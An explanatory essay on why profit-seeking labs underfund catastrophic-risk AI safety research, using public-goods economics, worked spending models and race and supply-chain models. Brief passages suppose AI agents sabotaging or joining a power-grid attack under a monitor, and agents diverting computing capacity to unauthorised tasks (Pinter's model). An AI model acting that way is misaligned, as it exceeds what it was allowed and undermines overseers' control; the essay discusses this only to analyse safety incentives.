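# Catastrophic-risk AI safety research as an underprovided public good

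## What is a public good, and which AI safety work is meant?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Catastrophic-risk safety research is the part that deals with very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a weapon able to kill thousands, or a system that its operators can no longer control. Universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies do some of this research. So do frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

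Most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt neither build nor buy AI systems, so a lab that makes these systems safer cannot charge those people for the protection. Economists call a good with this property a public good, and they have long predicted that profit-seeking firms will supply less of it than people would jointly be willing to pay for. This prediction fits some kinds of safety work much better than others, but discussions of the subject often don't distinguish between them.

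### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if its owner can stop people who have not paid from using it. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of good.

| | The owner can shut people out | Nobody can shut people out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an hour of computing time on an AI chip | Common-pool good: a public benchmark, which loses its value as a test once its questions leak into training data |
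| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a safety-testing tool that a firm licenses to paying labs | Public good: a published method for catching deception by a model; a lower chance of catastrophe |

Most inputs to safety research are private goods. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) classify computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent this way in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and several partner bodies.

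The benchmark example fits the common-pool cell only partly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for scoring models, and training on it uses it up, though reading it does not. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a question's power to tell the best systems apart as $\phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$, where $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the best models, and $\phi$ peaks where the two are equal. The term $z$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. Overuse of the benchmark raises $z$, much as overfishing depletes a fishery. But $c$ also rises, which makes the test less useful even if nobody misuses it.

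A good can also move from one category to another. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) recounts that the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom treated both excludability and rivalry as matters of degree. Whether an owner can exclude others depends on the available technology and institutions. A lab's unpublished safety method is a club good at most, but it becomes a public good when the lab publishes it, even though the method itself hasn't changed.

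"Public" here describes who benefits from a good, regardless of who pays for it. In *Which Goods Should Be Public*, the economist James Buchanan expressed the difference between private and public goods in terms of quantities. The amounts of a private good that people hold add up to the total, $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n = X$, whereas everybody has the whole of a purely public good, $x_1 = x_2 = \dots = x_n = X$.

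### Externality, free riding and Samuelson's condition

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. A lab that sells access to a model that could help someone start a pandemic imposes a risk on billions of people who are not party to the sale. Research that removes this risk benefits those same people, also outside any sale. *Private Good, Externality, Public Good*, an article from 1970, treats a public good as a special case of an externality, one that everybody enjoys in common. Economists use the word "spillover" for the benefits of research that go to people other than whoever paid for it.

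How much of a public good is enough? Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in 1954. Let $G$ be the amount of the good, $MB_i(G)$ the most that person $i$ would pay for one more unit of it, and $MC(G)$ the cost of that unit. Then the right amount is the one at which

$$MB_1(G) + MB_2(G) + \dots + MB_n(G) = MC(G).$$

The sum includes everyone's benefit because everyone enjoys the same unit. With a loaf of bread, as Buchanan observes in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, your bread is worth nothing to anybody else, so the condition reduces to your own valuation equalling the cost, which is the usual market outcome. For public goods, according to Bergstrom (1993) in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, the rule assumes non-distortionary taxes, meaning that raising the money does not change how people work, save or spend. Real taxes do change it, so Samuelson's condition is a target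 for an idealised economy and does not directly give a budget figure.

Suppose, for illustration, that one more research project costs $10 million, and three countries value the resulting drop in risk at $6 million, $5 million and $4 million. Together they gain $15 million, so the project is worth doing. Yet none of them would pay for it alone, and each does best if the other two pay. Enjoying a good that others pay for, and contributing less for that reason, is called free riding. Billing each country according to the value it reports does not solve the problem, because each then has a motive to understate that value. Samuelson called such answers "false signals", in a passage that Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) reproduces. He concluded that no decentralised system of prices could find the right amount of a public good.

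If the first country instead valued the project at $12 million, it would pay the full cost itself, and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position, and suggest that states might be such actors for AI safety. This is an exception to the claim that nobody will pay, but a weaker one to the claim that too little gets done, because the country stops paying when its own benefit from a further project drops below the cost, however much the others would still gain. Underprovision means spending below the level at which one more dollar would bring society one dollar of benefit.

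### Why markets undersupply research of any kind

Economists' argument that firms do too little research also applies to safety research. The classic statement, Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), gives three reasons.

Research is risky because nobody can predict its results from its inputs. A firm cannot buy insurance against failure, since a policy that paid out on failure would weaken the firm's incentive to succeed. A large company with many small projects can in effect insure itself, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

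His next reason is that the inventor can capture only part of the value. In Arrow's example, someone discovers through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat. Every user of the metal who relies on this property benefits, as do another inventor who is prompted to test chemically related metals and that inventor's customers. No patent office could trace and charge them all. Secrecy is imperfect too, since using information productively reveals some of it and employees carry it to their next employer. Even an honest sale is difficult, because a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay.

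The remaining reason is what Arrow called increasing returns in use. A finding costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or a thousand do, and sharing it costs almost nothing. The best price for an existing finding is therefore about zero, but no firm would have produced it at that price. A firm that manages to charge for the finding recovers its costs, but it also excludes people who could have used it at almost no extra cost.

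Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose output is used only in further research, and he concluded that government or some other body outside the profit-and-loss system had to pay. He acknowledged that deciding how much it should pay would be difficult. Four decades later, Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, complained that underinvestment was still poorly defined and that analysts seldom measured its impact. The theory therefore predicts with some confidence that there will be underinvestment, but not how much.

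Arrow's argument applies as much to capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, as to safety research. Findings about how to train a stronger model also leak, but labs pursue them anyway because a stronger model sells. If safety research is in a worse position than labs' other work, the reason must be who wants the results.

### Safety for customers and safety for everyone else

Suppose a bank uses a lab's model to answer its customers' questions, and the model sometimes invents a fee. The bank will complain, and it will switch to another provider if the lab doesn't fix the problem. Fixing it is product safety work, which makes a model more reliable or acceptable to the lab's paying customers.

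Suppose the same lab runs trials to learn whether its model gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus, and then looks for a way to remove that help. This is catastrophic-risk safety research. The bank has no use for it, and nearly all the people it might save from an outbreak have no dealings with the lab. The lab therefore faces a second difficulty in addition to Arrow's general one, because it could sell hardly any of the benefit even if it kept every finding to itself.

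Much work falls between these examples. Defences against prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules spare corporate customers embarrassment and also keep attackers from getting weapons advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of which outputs are better, also has both commercial and safety uses.

Whether safety work addresses catastrophic risk is a separate question from whether it also advances capability. Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work by how far it can be separated from capability gains. They class monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms as separable, and technical alignment research, reliability improvements and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided) as entangled. But the separable group includes monitors that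 flag discriminatory output, which plenty of businesses would pay for, while scalable oversight, which they class as entangled, is meant in large part to prevent loss of control. A lab's total for "safety" is therefore a poor guide to how much it spends for the sake of people who will never be its customers.

### Knowledge, application and lower risk

Even within catastrophic-risk research, "AI safety is a public good" can refer to the knowledge that research produces, a lab's use of that knowledge, or the lower risk that follows. For example, a lab might work out how to build a monitor, a second model that reads everything an AI agent does and halts actions that look like sabotage.

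The knowledge is how to build the monitor. It is nonrival because any number of labs can use it without using it up. It is also partly excludable because the lab that invented the monitor can keep the method secret for a while, although it may leak in the ways Arrow described. The degree of excludability depends on that lab's choices.

Applying the recipe, however, requires private goods. Running the monitor takes chips that could have served customers, and engineers have to adapt it to each new model. A rival lab can download the recipe for free, but publication doesn't make its models any safer unless the lab also commits the chips and engineering time to apply it.

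A lab can keep the recipe for its monitor secret, but it cannot exclude anyone from the lower risk that the monitor provides. Suppose the monitor stops one of the lab's agents from joining an attack on a power grid. Everyone in the city keeps their electricity, including people who have never heard of the lab and people who work for its competitors. The lab cannot limit this protection to subscribers.

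Secrecy makes that benefit smaller, because a monitor that one lab keeps secret covers only that lab's agents. But secrecy does not let the lab sell the benefit, so the public-good argument does not depend on labs being open with their research.

Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish the "core" good, meaning safe and controllable AI, from the tools for providing it, which may be rival or excludable. They apply the distinction less strictly in places. For example, they call AI safety nonexcludable partly because techniques eventually spread through a tradition of open preprints and open-source code. That is true of much past work, but the tradition could change. The point about the power grid would hold even if researchers stopped publishing entirely.

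### AI safety as a global public good

A global public good is a public good whose benefits reach every country. Blomquist and colleagues apply the standard reasoning at that scale. A company pays for safety measures but cannot capture their benefits, and a government that expects other governments to act can save its money. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure the shortfall, and it notes that its sixteen authors do not necessarily agree with every point. Their definition of "safety" also includes work on bias and privacy, which is less clearly a public good because paying customers often care about both.

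The term was already in some diplomatic use when the paper was written, and the paper is useful partly because it shows how loosely people used it. It compares four statements from 2024. Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice mainly meant safety protocols and means of verification. The 21 researchers and policy specialists who signed the Manhattan Declaration meant scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report launched in Shanghai used the term for the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body used it for several of these together. Most of these are tools or knowledge, and even a generous supply of all of them could leave the risk unchanged.

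The paper's account of how contributions combine is more useful for thinking about funding. Sometimes the total matters, as when countries jointly phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sometimes a single best effort is enough, as with the paper's example of a fundamental advance in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. Sometimes safety is only as good as its weakest link, because unsafe development in one place endangers people everywhere. Producing safety knowledge mostly fits the best-effort case and applying it mostly fits the weakest-link case, so one rich funder could in principle pay for a discovery on everyone's behalf but could not so easily pay to have it used in every lab.

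The paper raises several doubts about its own framing. One is that calling safety everyone's responsibility will let the leading labs and states avoid theirs. This is a fair warning about rhetoric, but the economic concept doesn't imply shared blame. Economists call clean air a public good and still want the polluter to pay. The "safety-capability paradox" is a more fundamental problem because it concerns the good itself. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model may help an overseer, but they may also help someone build a more dangerous system, so a government could have reason to withhold a safety advance from its rivals. The same overlap invites "safety-washing", or presenting capability work as safety work. If a published method raises one risk while lowering another, its net benefit to others is smaller, and there may be none.

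They also report a worry that poorer countries may see safety requirements as an unfair barrier to their own development. This worry applies much more to binding rules than to research, because publishing a method doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

Their last doubt is about private investment, since companies may make fewer safety advances if the world expects them to bear the cost and give the results away. This is Arrow's dilemma, in which free distribution is best for existing findings but discourages new ones. The authors suggest passing methods through trusted intermediaries or disclosing them selectively. These arrangements could protect sensitive details, but would not by themselves repay the lab that did the work.

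## Why would a profit-seeking lab spend too little?

How much a lab will pay to prevent a catastrophe depends on how much of the harm the lab itself would bear. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies will do too little about harms to people who don't use their products. A small economic model shows how far spending would fall short for any given set of numbers, and makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

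### The lab's choice and society's

Suppose that without any safety research, AI systems have a probability $p_0$ of causing a catastrophe over some period. Spending $X$ dollars on research lowers this to

$$p(X) = p_0 e^{-X/k}.$$

The constant $k$, also in dollars, measures how expensive it is to reduce the risk. Every $0.69k$ spent halves the remaining risk, so the first dollars reduce it the most and the risk never reaches zero.

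If the catastrophe would cost society $L$ dollars, society's whole bill is the research plus the expected loss that remains:

$$X + p_0 L e^{-X/k}.$$

The bill is smallest when the last dollar of research removes exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p_0 L}{k}\,e^{-X/k} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X^* = k\ln\frac{p_0 L}{k}.$$

This is Samuelson's condition again, with everybody's losses already added together in $L$. A profit-seeking lab does the same sum on its own books. It bears only a share $s$ of the loss, so $sL$ takes the place of $L$:

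$$X_{\text{lab}} = k\ln\frac{p_0 sL}{k}, \qquad X^* - X_{\text{lab}} = k\ln\frac{1}{s}.$$

The shortfall doesn't depend on the starting probability or the size of the loss, as long as both spending levels are positive. Two people can therefore disagree wildly about how likely a catastrophe is and still agree on the shortfall, provided they agree on $k$ and $s$. At the point where the lab stops spending, another dollar of research would save society $1/s$ dollars.

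These numbers are illustrative, and *k* in particular is a guess. Suppose the starting risk is 1%, the loss is $100 trillion and *k* is $5 billion. The lab is worth $1 trillion and its owners can lose no more than that, so its share *s* of the loss is 1%. A court could order the lab to pay more, but the lab would not have the money. Economists call a company judgment-proof when the damages it causes exceed its assets.

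Society's expected loss is then $1 trillion, which is 200 times *k*, so the right amount to spend on research is $5 billion × ln 200, or about $26.5 billion. The lab expects to lose $10 billion, which is twice *k*, so it spends $5 billion × ln 2, or about $3.5 billion. This leaves the risk at 0.5%, whereas spending the right amount would have reduced it to 0.005%.

This lab has spent billions to halve the danger to itself, so it isn't indifferent, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference among the things that make AI risks worse. Spending another $1 billion would reduce the lab's own expected loss by about $0.9 billion, leaving its shareholders slightly poorer, but it would reduce the expected loss to society by about $91 billion.

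### Free riding among labs

Now suppose there are four such labs, each worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them would wipe out all four. A finding made by one lab works equally well in the others, so their spending can be added together.

Each lab still weighs the next dollar of safety spending against the risk to its own $1 trillion in shareholder wealth, taking into account what the others have already spent. Once the four have spent a total of $3.5 billion, none gains by spending more. That total is the same as with a single lab, even though four times as much shareholder wealth is at risk. The calculation doesn't determine how they split it. They might spend about $0.9 billion each, or one might spend the full amount. If one lab were worth $2 trillion instead, it would spend $6.9 billion and the other three would spend nothing.

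If the four decided together, they would count their combined potential loss of $4 trillion and spend $5 billion × ln 8, or about $10.4 billion.

| Who decides | Loss they count | Total spent on research | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | $1 trillion | $3.5 billion | 0.5% |
| Four labs, each for itself | $1 trillion each | $3.5 billion | 0.5% |
| Four labs jointly | $4 trillion | $10.4 billion | 0.125% |
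| Society | $100 trillion | $26.5 billion | 0.005% |

Every lab would be better off under the joint plan, with its research spending and remaining expected loss totaling about $3.9 billion instead of $5.9 billion. But if three labs each pay their $2.6 billion, the fourth does better still by paying nothing, because it then bears only an expected loss of $2.1 billion. The plan therefore needs a way to hold labs to it, such as a contract or an outside enforcer.

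*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs cooperate in this way on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. In the example, cooperation closes only 30% of the spending gap but removes three quarters of the avoidable risk, because the first dollars spent reduce risk the most. The remaining gap comes from the other $96 trillion, which belongs to people outside the labs.

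Separate and joint calculations also give different results in models of a quite different kind. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task people can. Even a player that fully accounts for its own loss in a catastrophe deploys too early, because the two players' combined loss is twice as large.

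When there are very many firms, nobody has a reason to consider their effect on the common risk. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy of small firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, and the more they divert in total, the more likely it is that a loss will hit every firm. Investors account for that loss when they value AI capacity, but they take its probability as given because no single firm can change it.

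Pinter's model also gives a reason to doubt that safety spending reliably lowers risk. If all the firms pay more to verify what their agents do, the agents do more useful work, firms want more labour to go with it, and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less profit, which restores part of the agents' incentive to divert capacity. People do not necessarily end up better off, but they can gain from a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification. The size of these effects is unclear. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little amplification from the common risk, but these are guesses by language models about a stylised economy.

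### If research works less well, or less surely

The exponential curve is mathematically convenient, but no one has shown that safety research follows it. Suppose instead that every dollar reduces risk by the same amount until the useful projects run out. Then society and the lab should each want to fund either every project or none. If $1 billion removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, it saves society $50 billion but the lab only $0.5 billion, so society should fund every project and the lab will fund none. If $1 billion removed 0.2 points, it would save the lab $2 billion, so the lab would also fund every project and there would be no gap between its spending and what is best for society.

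Research might also be harder than in the example. With *k* at $50 billion, society should spend about $150 billion, but the lab still spends nothing because the first dollar saves it only 20 cents. With *k* at $1 trillion or more, research does so little that society shouldn't pay for it either. Research is therefore underprovided only if it works at least somewhat, and someone who thinks current safety research achieves almost nothing has no reason to accept the argument for more of it.

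The exponential form also limits how much the lab will spend, whatever the value of *k*. Spending peaks at 37% of the lab's expected loss, which happens when *k* is also 37% of that loss. In the example, the peak is $3.7 billion, so the lab is already close to the most it would ever spend. The equivalent limit for society is $368 billion.

Uncertainty about whether research works cuts the lab's budget by a much larger share than society's. If there is an even chance that the whole research programme fails, the expected benefit of each dollar halves. Society's best budget then falls from $26.5 billion to $23.0 billion, while the lab's falls from $3.5 billion to zero. A lab whose owners dislike risk would be even more reluctant to spend because, as Arrow pointed out, no insurer will cover failed research.

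The drop to zero is a corner solution. The logarithm in the formula is positive only when the lab's expected loss exceeds *k*. With a 1% risk and *k* at $5 billion, the lab needs more than $500 billion at stake before it spends anything. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). On these invented parameters, a lab of that size would have spent nothing. The shortfall is then society's entire $26.5 billion, and the formula for the gap no longer applies.

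A similar threshold appears in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms deploying AI under the threat of cyberattack. The model's social planner solves the same problem as the firm, but with the loss multiplied by $1+e$, where $e$ is the harm to outsiders for each dollar of harm to the firm. A share $s$ of 1% corresponds to an $e$ of 99. The equations imply that a firm spends nothing on defence if its loss is small enough, and that for some range of losses the planner would spend but the firm doesn't.

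The firm in that model also decides how much AI to deploy. A planner who counts the harm to outsiders would sometimes deploy none, even where the firm would go ahead. A lab can also lower risk without doing research, for example by training a weaker model or holding one back. The research budget calculation treats the lab's other plans as fixed, so its social optimum is the best amount of research for a lab that is going ahead anyway.

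### Harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, lists market failures as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. According to the report, private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Many potential AI harms would fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to pay for research that reduces them.

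All three features can reduce the loss that the lab counts. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly that few victims find it worth suing, so the lab bears a smaller share of it. If the catastrophe lies ten years ahead and the lab discounts the future at 10% a year, its $1 trillion loss counts for $386 billion today. That is below the $500 billion threshold, so the lab spends nothing, while a society discounting at 3% would still want to spend about $25 billion. A lab that sees only a 40% chance of anyone tracing the harm to it would count the $1 trillion as $400 billion, and would again spend nothing. Tracing matters only for disasters that would otherwise leave the lab intact, since one that destroys the whole economy destroys the lab whether or not anyone identifies the cause.

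Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes non-consensual intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the product's cost. This is a good example of an externality, but a company could in principle compensate those victims. It couldn't cover most of the loss from a large enough disaster, even with perfect tracing and prompt courts. A fully liable lab worth $1 trillion would bear all of a $500 billion loss, 1% of a $100 trillion loss and 0.1% of a $1 quadrillion loss. The lab's share of the loss, *s*, therefore shrinks as the disaster grows, and its incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes. Its safety budget is the same for the two larger disasters, while the best budget for society is $11.5 billion higher for the largest.

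Bengio and colleagues also mention unclear liability and the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release. They write cautiously about research, and for the general claim about incentives they cite a textbook on environmental policy, a review of tobacco regulation and work on corporate short-termism. The evidence is thus mostly theory and analogy. The first edition of the series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It pointed to early commercial airlines, which sometimes compromised on safety when their profit margins were thin, but added that concern for reputation could have the opposite effect.

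### If the lab earns something from safety

The example so far assumes that the lab gains nothing from its research except a lower chance of ruin. Suppose each dollar of research also brings in 50 cents of profit from customers who like the safer model. The lab's net cost halves, and its spending doubles to $6.9 billion. But if the added safety is worth 50 cents to those customers, society's net cost also halves. The best budget for society then rises by the same $3.5 billion, and the gap remains $23 billion. Commercial usefulness can therefore raise safety spending substantially without reducing the shortfall. If a dollar of research brings in more than a dollar of profit, as product safety work often does, the lab will spend it even if it ignores catastrophic risk.

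The lab's spending changes more when it captures part of the benefit to outsiders, perhaps because a government pays it for lowering the risk or because its owners care about strangers. Raising its share of the total benefit to society from 1% to 10% takes its spending to $15.0 billion, which closes half the gap. On the exponential curve, every tenfold increase in the share adds $11.5 billion.

A lab that sells through other companies tends to capture less of the value of its safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider of a language model serves several competing firms that build products on it. Competition on safety generally leads those firms to invest more in it than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, which corresponds to a frontier lab, may still invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the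 surplus its safety work creates.

### Upfront costs and spillovers

Much research requires a large outlay before it has any effect on risk. A team may spend years finding out whether an approach can work, and this costs the same whether the lab later has one customer or a billion. In the worked example, the lab's $3.5 billion of research cut its expected loss by $5 billion, a net gain of about $1.5 billion. If the work first required $2 billion of groundwork, that would exceed the gain, and the lab would do none of the research. Four labs acting jointly could justify spending up to about $24.6 billion on groundwork, and for society the project would be worth starting even if the groundwork cost hundreds of billions.

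Trout argues that this problem, combined with spillovers, leads to too little exploratory safety research. Trout draws partly on the economics of product safety. When firms must pay for safety research before they produce anything, stronger competition leaves each with fewer sales over which to recover the cost, so they invest less. Trout also expects spillovers to be large for AI safety because its results are mostly ideas and algorithms, and economists find that these leak more readily than other assets do.

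The argument concerns the more basic kinds of safety research. Trout grants that much safety research makes marginal improvements to known methods, and that labs have refined RLHF and its descendants extensively. But many experts doubt that refinements will be enough for much more capable systems, and some call for designs that are safe from the start or that come with mathematical guarantees. Such work might require breakthroughs, and Arrow expected markets to neglect this kind of research most.

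Trout supports this by noting that the relevant fields are young, including testing models for dangerous capabilities and controlling AI systems that one cannot trust. Young fields probably do have discoveries left to make, but that alone doesn't show that firms are funding too few of them, and Trout says only that one should "strongly suspect" an undersupply. Trout also works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance as a way to pool this research, which is a reason to check the argument with some care, though the spillover theory is standard and long predates that proposal.

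Evidence from other industries is mixed. Farber and Martin found in 1986 that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, as one would expect if competition makes fixed safety costs harder to recover. Later work contradicted this finding, and Trout concludes that the evidence is too sparse for confidence either way.

Spillovers are also less harmful than their role in this argument suggests. The four labs in the earlier example could all use each other's findings. If every finding worked only in the lab that made it, and each lab accounted for a quarter of the 1% risk, society would need four separate research programmes of about $19.6 billion each. Together they would cost $78 billion and achieve less than $26.5 billion of shared research. The labs would spend nothing, because each could reduce only its own quarter of the risk. A policy of restricting safety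 research to the lab that produced it, so that the lab keeps the benefit, would give up most of what makes the research cheap for society.

Trout's closest thing to direct evidence is a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% of whom wanted safety research prioritised "more" or "much more". When a version of the question included biased AI decisions among its examples of safety research, the combined share stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But the survey asked about priorities in general, so respondents may have wanted the extra research to come from universities or governments. The answers also don't show whether another dollar spent by a lab would bring society more than a dollar of benefit.

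## What does competition between labs do to safety spending?

Competition between labs could push safety spending either way. The four labs in the earlier example were not racing, so safety research cost them only money. They still spent too little on it because most of the loss fell on other people. When labs race, safety work also delays them, which gives them another reason to cut it. But labs also compete for customers, who may prefer the safer product.

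### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $\mu$. The team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, regardless of the losers' precautions.

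A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. The team that takes the fewest precautions will almost certainly win if $\mu$ is 0.1, but skipping them hardly helps if $\mu$ is 10.

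Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $s(1-e)$, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. On the other side, the team would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and there it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

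$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{or } s = 1 \text{ if } \mu \ge en.$$

With two teams and both $\mu$ and $e$ at 1, each team chooses $s = 0.5$, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins the race half the time, as it would if both had chosen total safety, but the risk of disaster halves its expected payoff.

Halving the enmity brings both teams back to total safety. Adding three more teams at full enmity raises the risk to 80%, because a team that seldom wins has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu$ is 1:

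| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The paper's surprising result is that information can reduce precautions. A team that knows its own capability $x$, but nobody else's, chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team race at full enmity, $s = x/2$, so the strongest possible team takes the same precautions as before and every weaker team takes fewer.

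If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team must lower its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It gains from this only if its expected payoff from winning, about $s - \Delta$, exceeds the $s(1-e)$ it expects from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of up to $\Delta/e$, which falls to zero when the two teams are evenly matched.

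Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They don't estimate $\mu$ or $e$ for real developers, so the percentages are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts. The teams in their model care only about themselves, and the model leaves out people outside the race, so the damage from racing adds to the shortfall in the earlier example.

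### Competing for customers

Competition works differently in Tsoy's supply chain, where firms buy access to a provider's language model and compete for customers. In the example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every client. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product, and finally how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit sold is

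$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is now the provider's safety data and $k$ is the firm's own. The constant $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because they fit the firm's task less well, and $\beta$ sets how quickly more data reduce accidents.

In Tsoy's model, safety lowers a firm's costs, which helps it win business. Some of that business comes from competitors, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry. A firm therefore gains $(2 + \gamma(m-2))/(2-\gamma)$ times as much from cutting its own unit cost as the industry does, where $m$ is the number of firms and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.3 for two firms and 2.3 for five. As a result, firms invest more in safety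 than would maximize the industry's total profit.

In the same model, each firm's safety target falls as more firms enter, because each has fewer sales over which to recover the cost. Five competing firms spend more on safety than a five-firm cartel would, but each may still aim for less safety than either firm in a two-firm market, so the result does not show that competition makes AI safer overall.

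The provider's shortfall comes from bargaining over fees. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5, and the provider has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription. As long as its clients do some safety training themselves, the provider does about a quarter of the amount that would maximise joint profit. The finished products are no less safe, because the clients make up the difference, but each client pays for work that the provider could have done once.

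The provider's investment determines how safe the products are only when it is large enough that its clients invest nothing in safety themselves. In that case the provider may not underinvest, because rivalry between the firms also raises what they will pay for safety. With $\gamma$ still at 0.5, a provider with half the bargaining power invests less than would maximize the industry's profit if it has two clients, and slightly more if it has five.

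Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and concludes that competition would lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged, provided clients find it hard to switch. That conclusion seems premature, because a provider's return on safety grows with the number of clients it serves, and providers that share a market have fewer clients each.

### Why the two models disagree

The race and supply-chain models disagree because they differ on who bears the losses from an accident, and when. In the supply-chain model, a precaution saves a firm money because the firm soon bears the losses from its own accidents. A travel agency whose chatbot makes mistakes, for example, loses bookings while its competitors are unharmed. In the race model, a precaution lowers a team's score, and no team suffers a loss from an accident until one of them has won. A disaster is then equally bad for every team,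 whoever caused it.

Tsoy's model covers accidents that happen often enough for more data to reduce them predictably, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it is a model of product safety work. Competition can lead the same lab to spend heavily on stopping its model from making up fees, because customers would leave, and to cut short its tests for whether the model helps people make viruses, because those tests delay a release. Safety work would then shift towards problems customers notice, and total safety spending could rise while catastrophic-risk research fell.

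The race model, by contrast, overstates the pressure to skimp on safety. It has one finish and one prize, whereas real labs release one AI model after another and several make money at the same time. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, enmity in the race model's sense is low, and so is the pressure to skimp. How bad the race is therefore depends largely on whether the labs believe one of them will pull permanently ahead.

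### One lab's discovery, every lab's precautions

Neither model covers sharing in much detail, and in the earlier example the labs' research budgets simply added up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the best-effort and weakest-link cases that Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI safety. In the best-effort case, which he called "best-shot", the amount of the good is $X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. In the "weakest-link" case it is $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. He illustrated this with an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest section.

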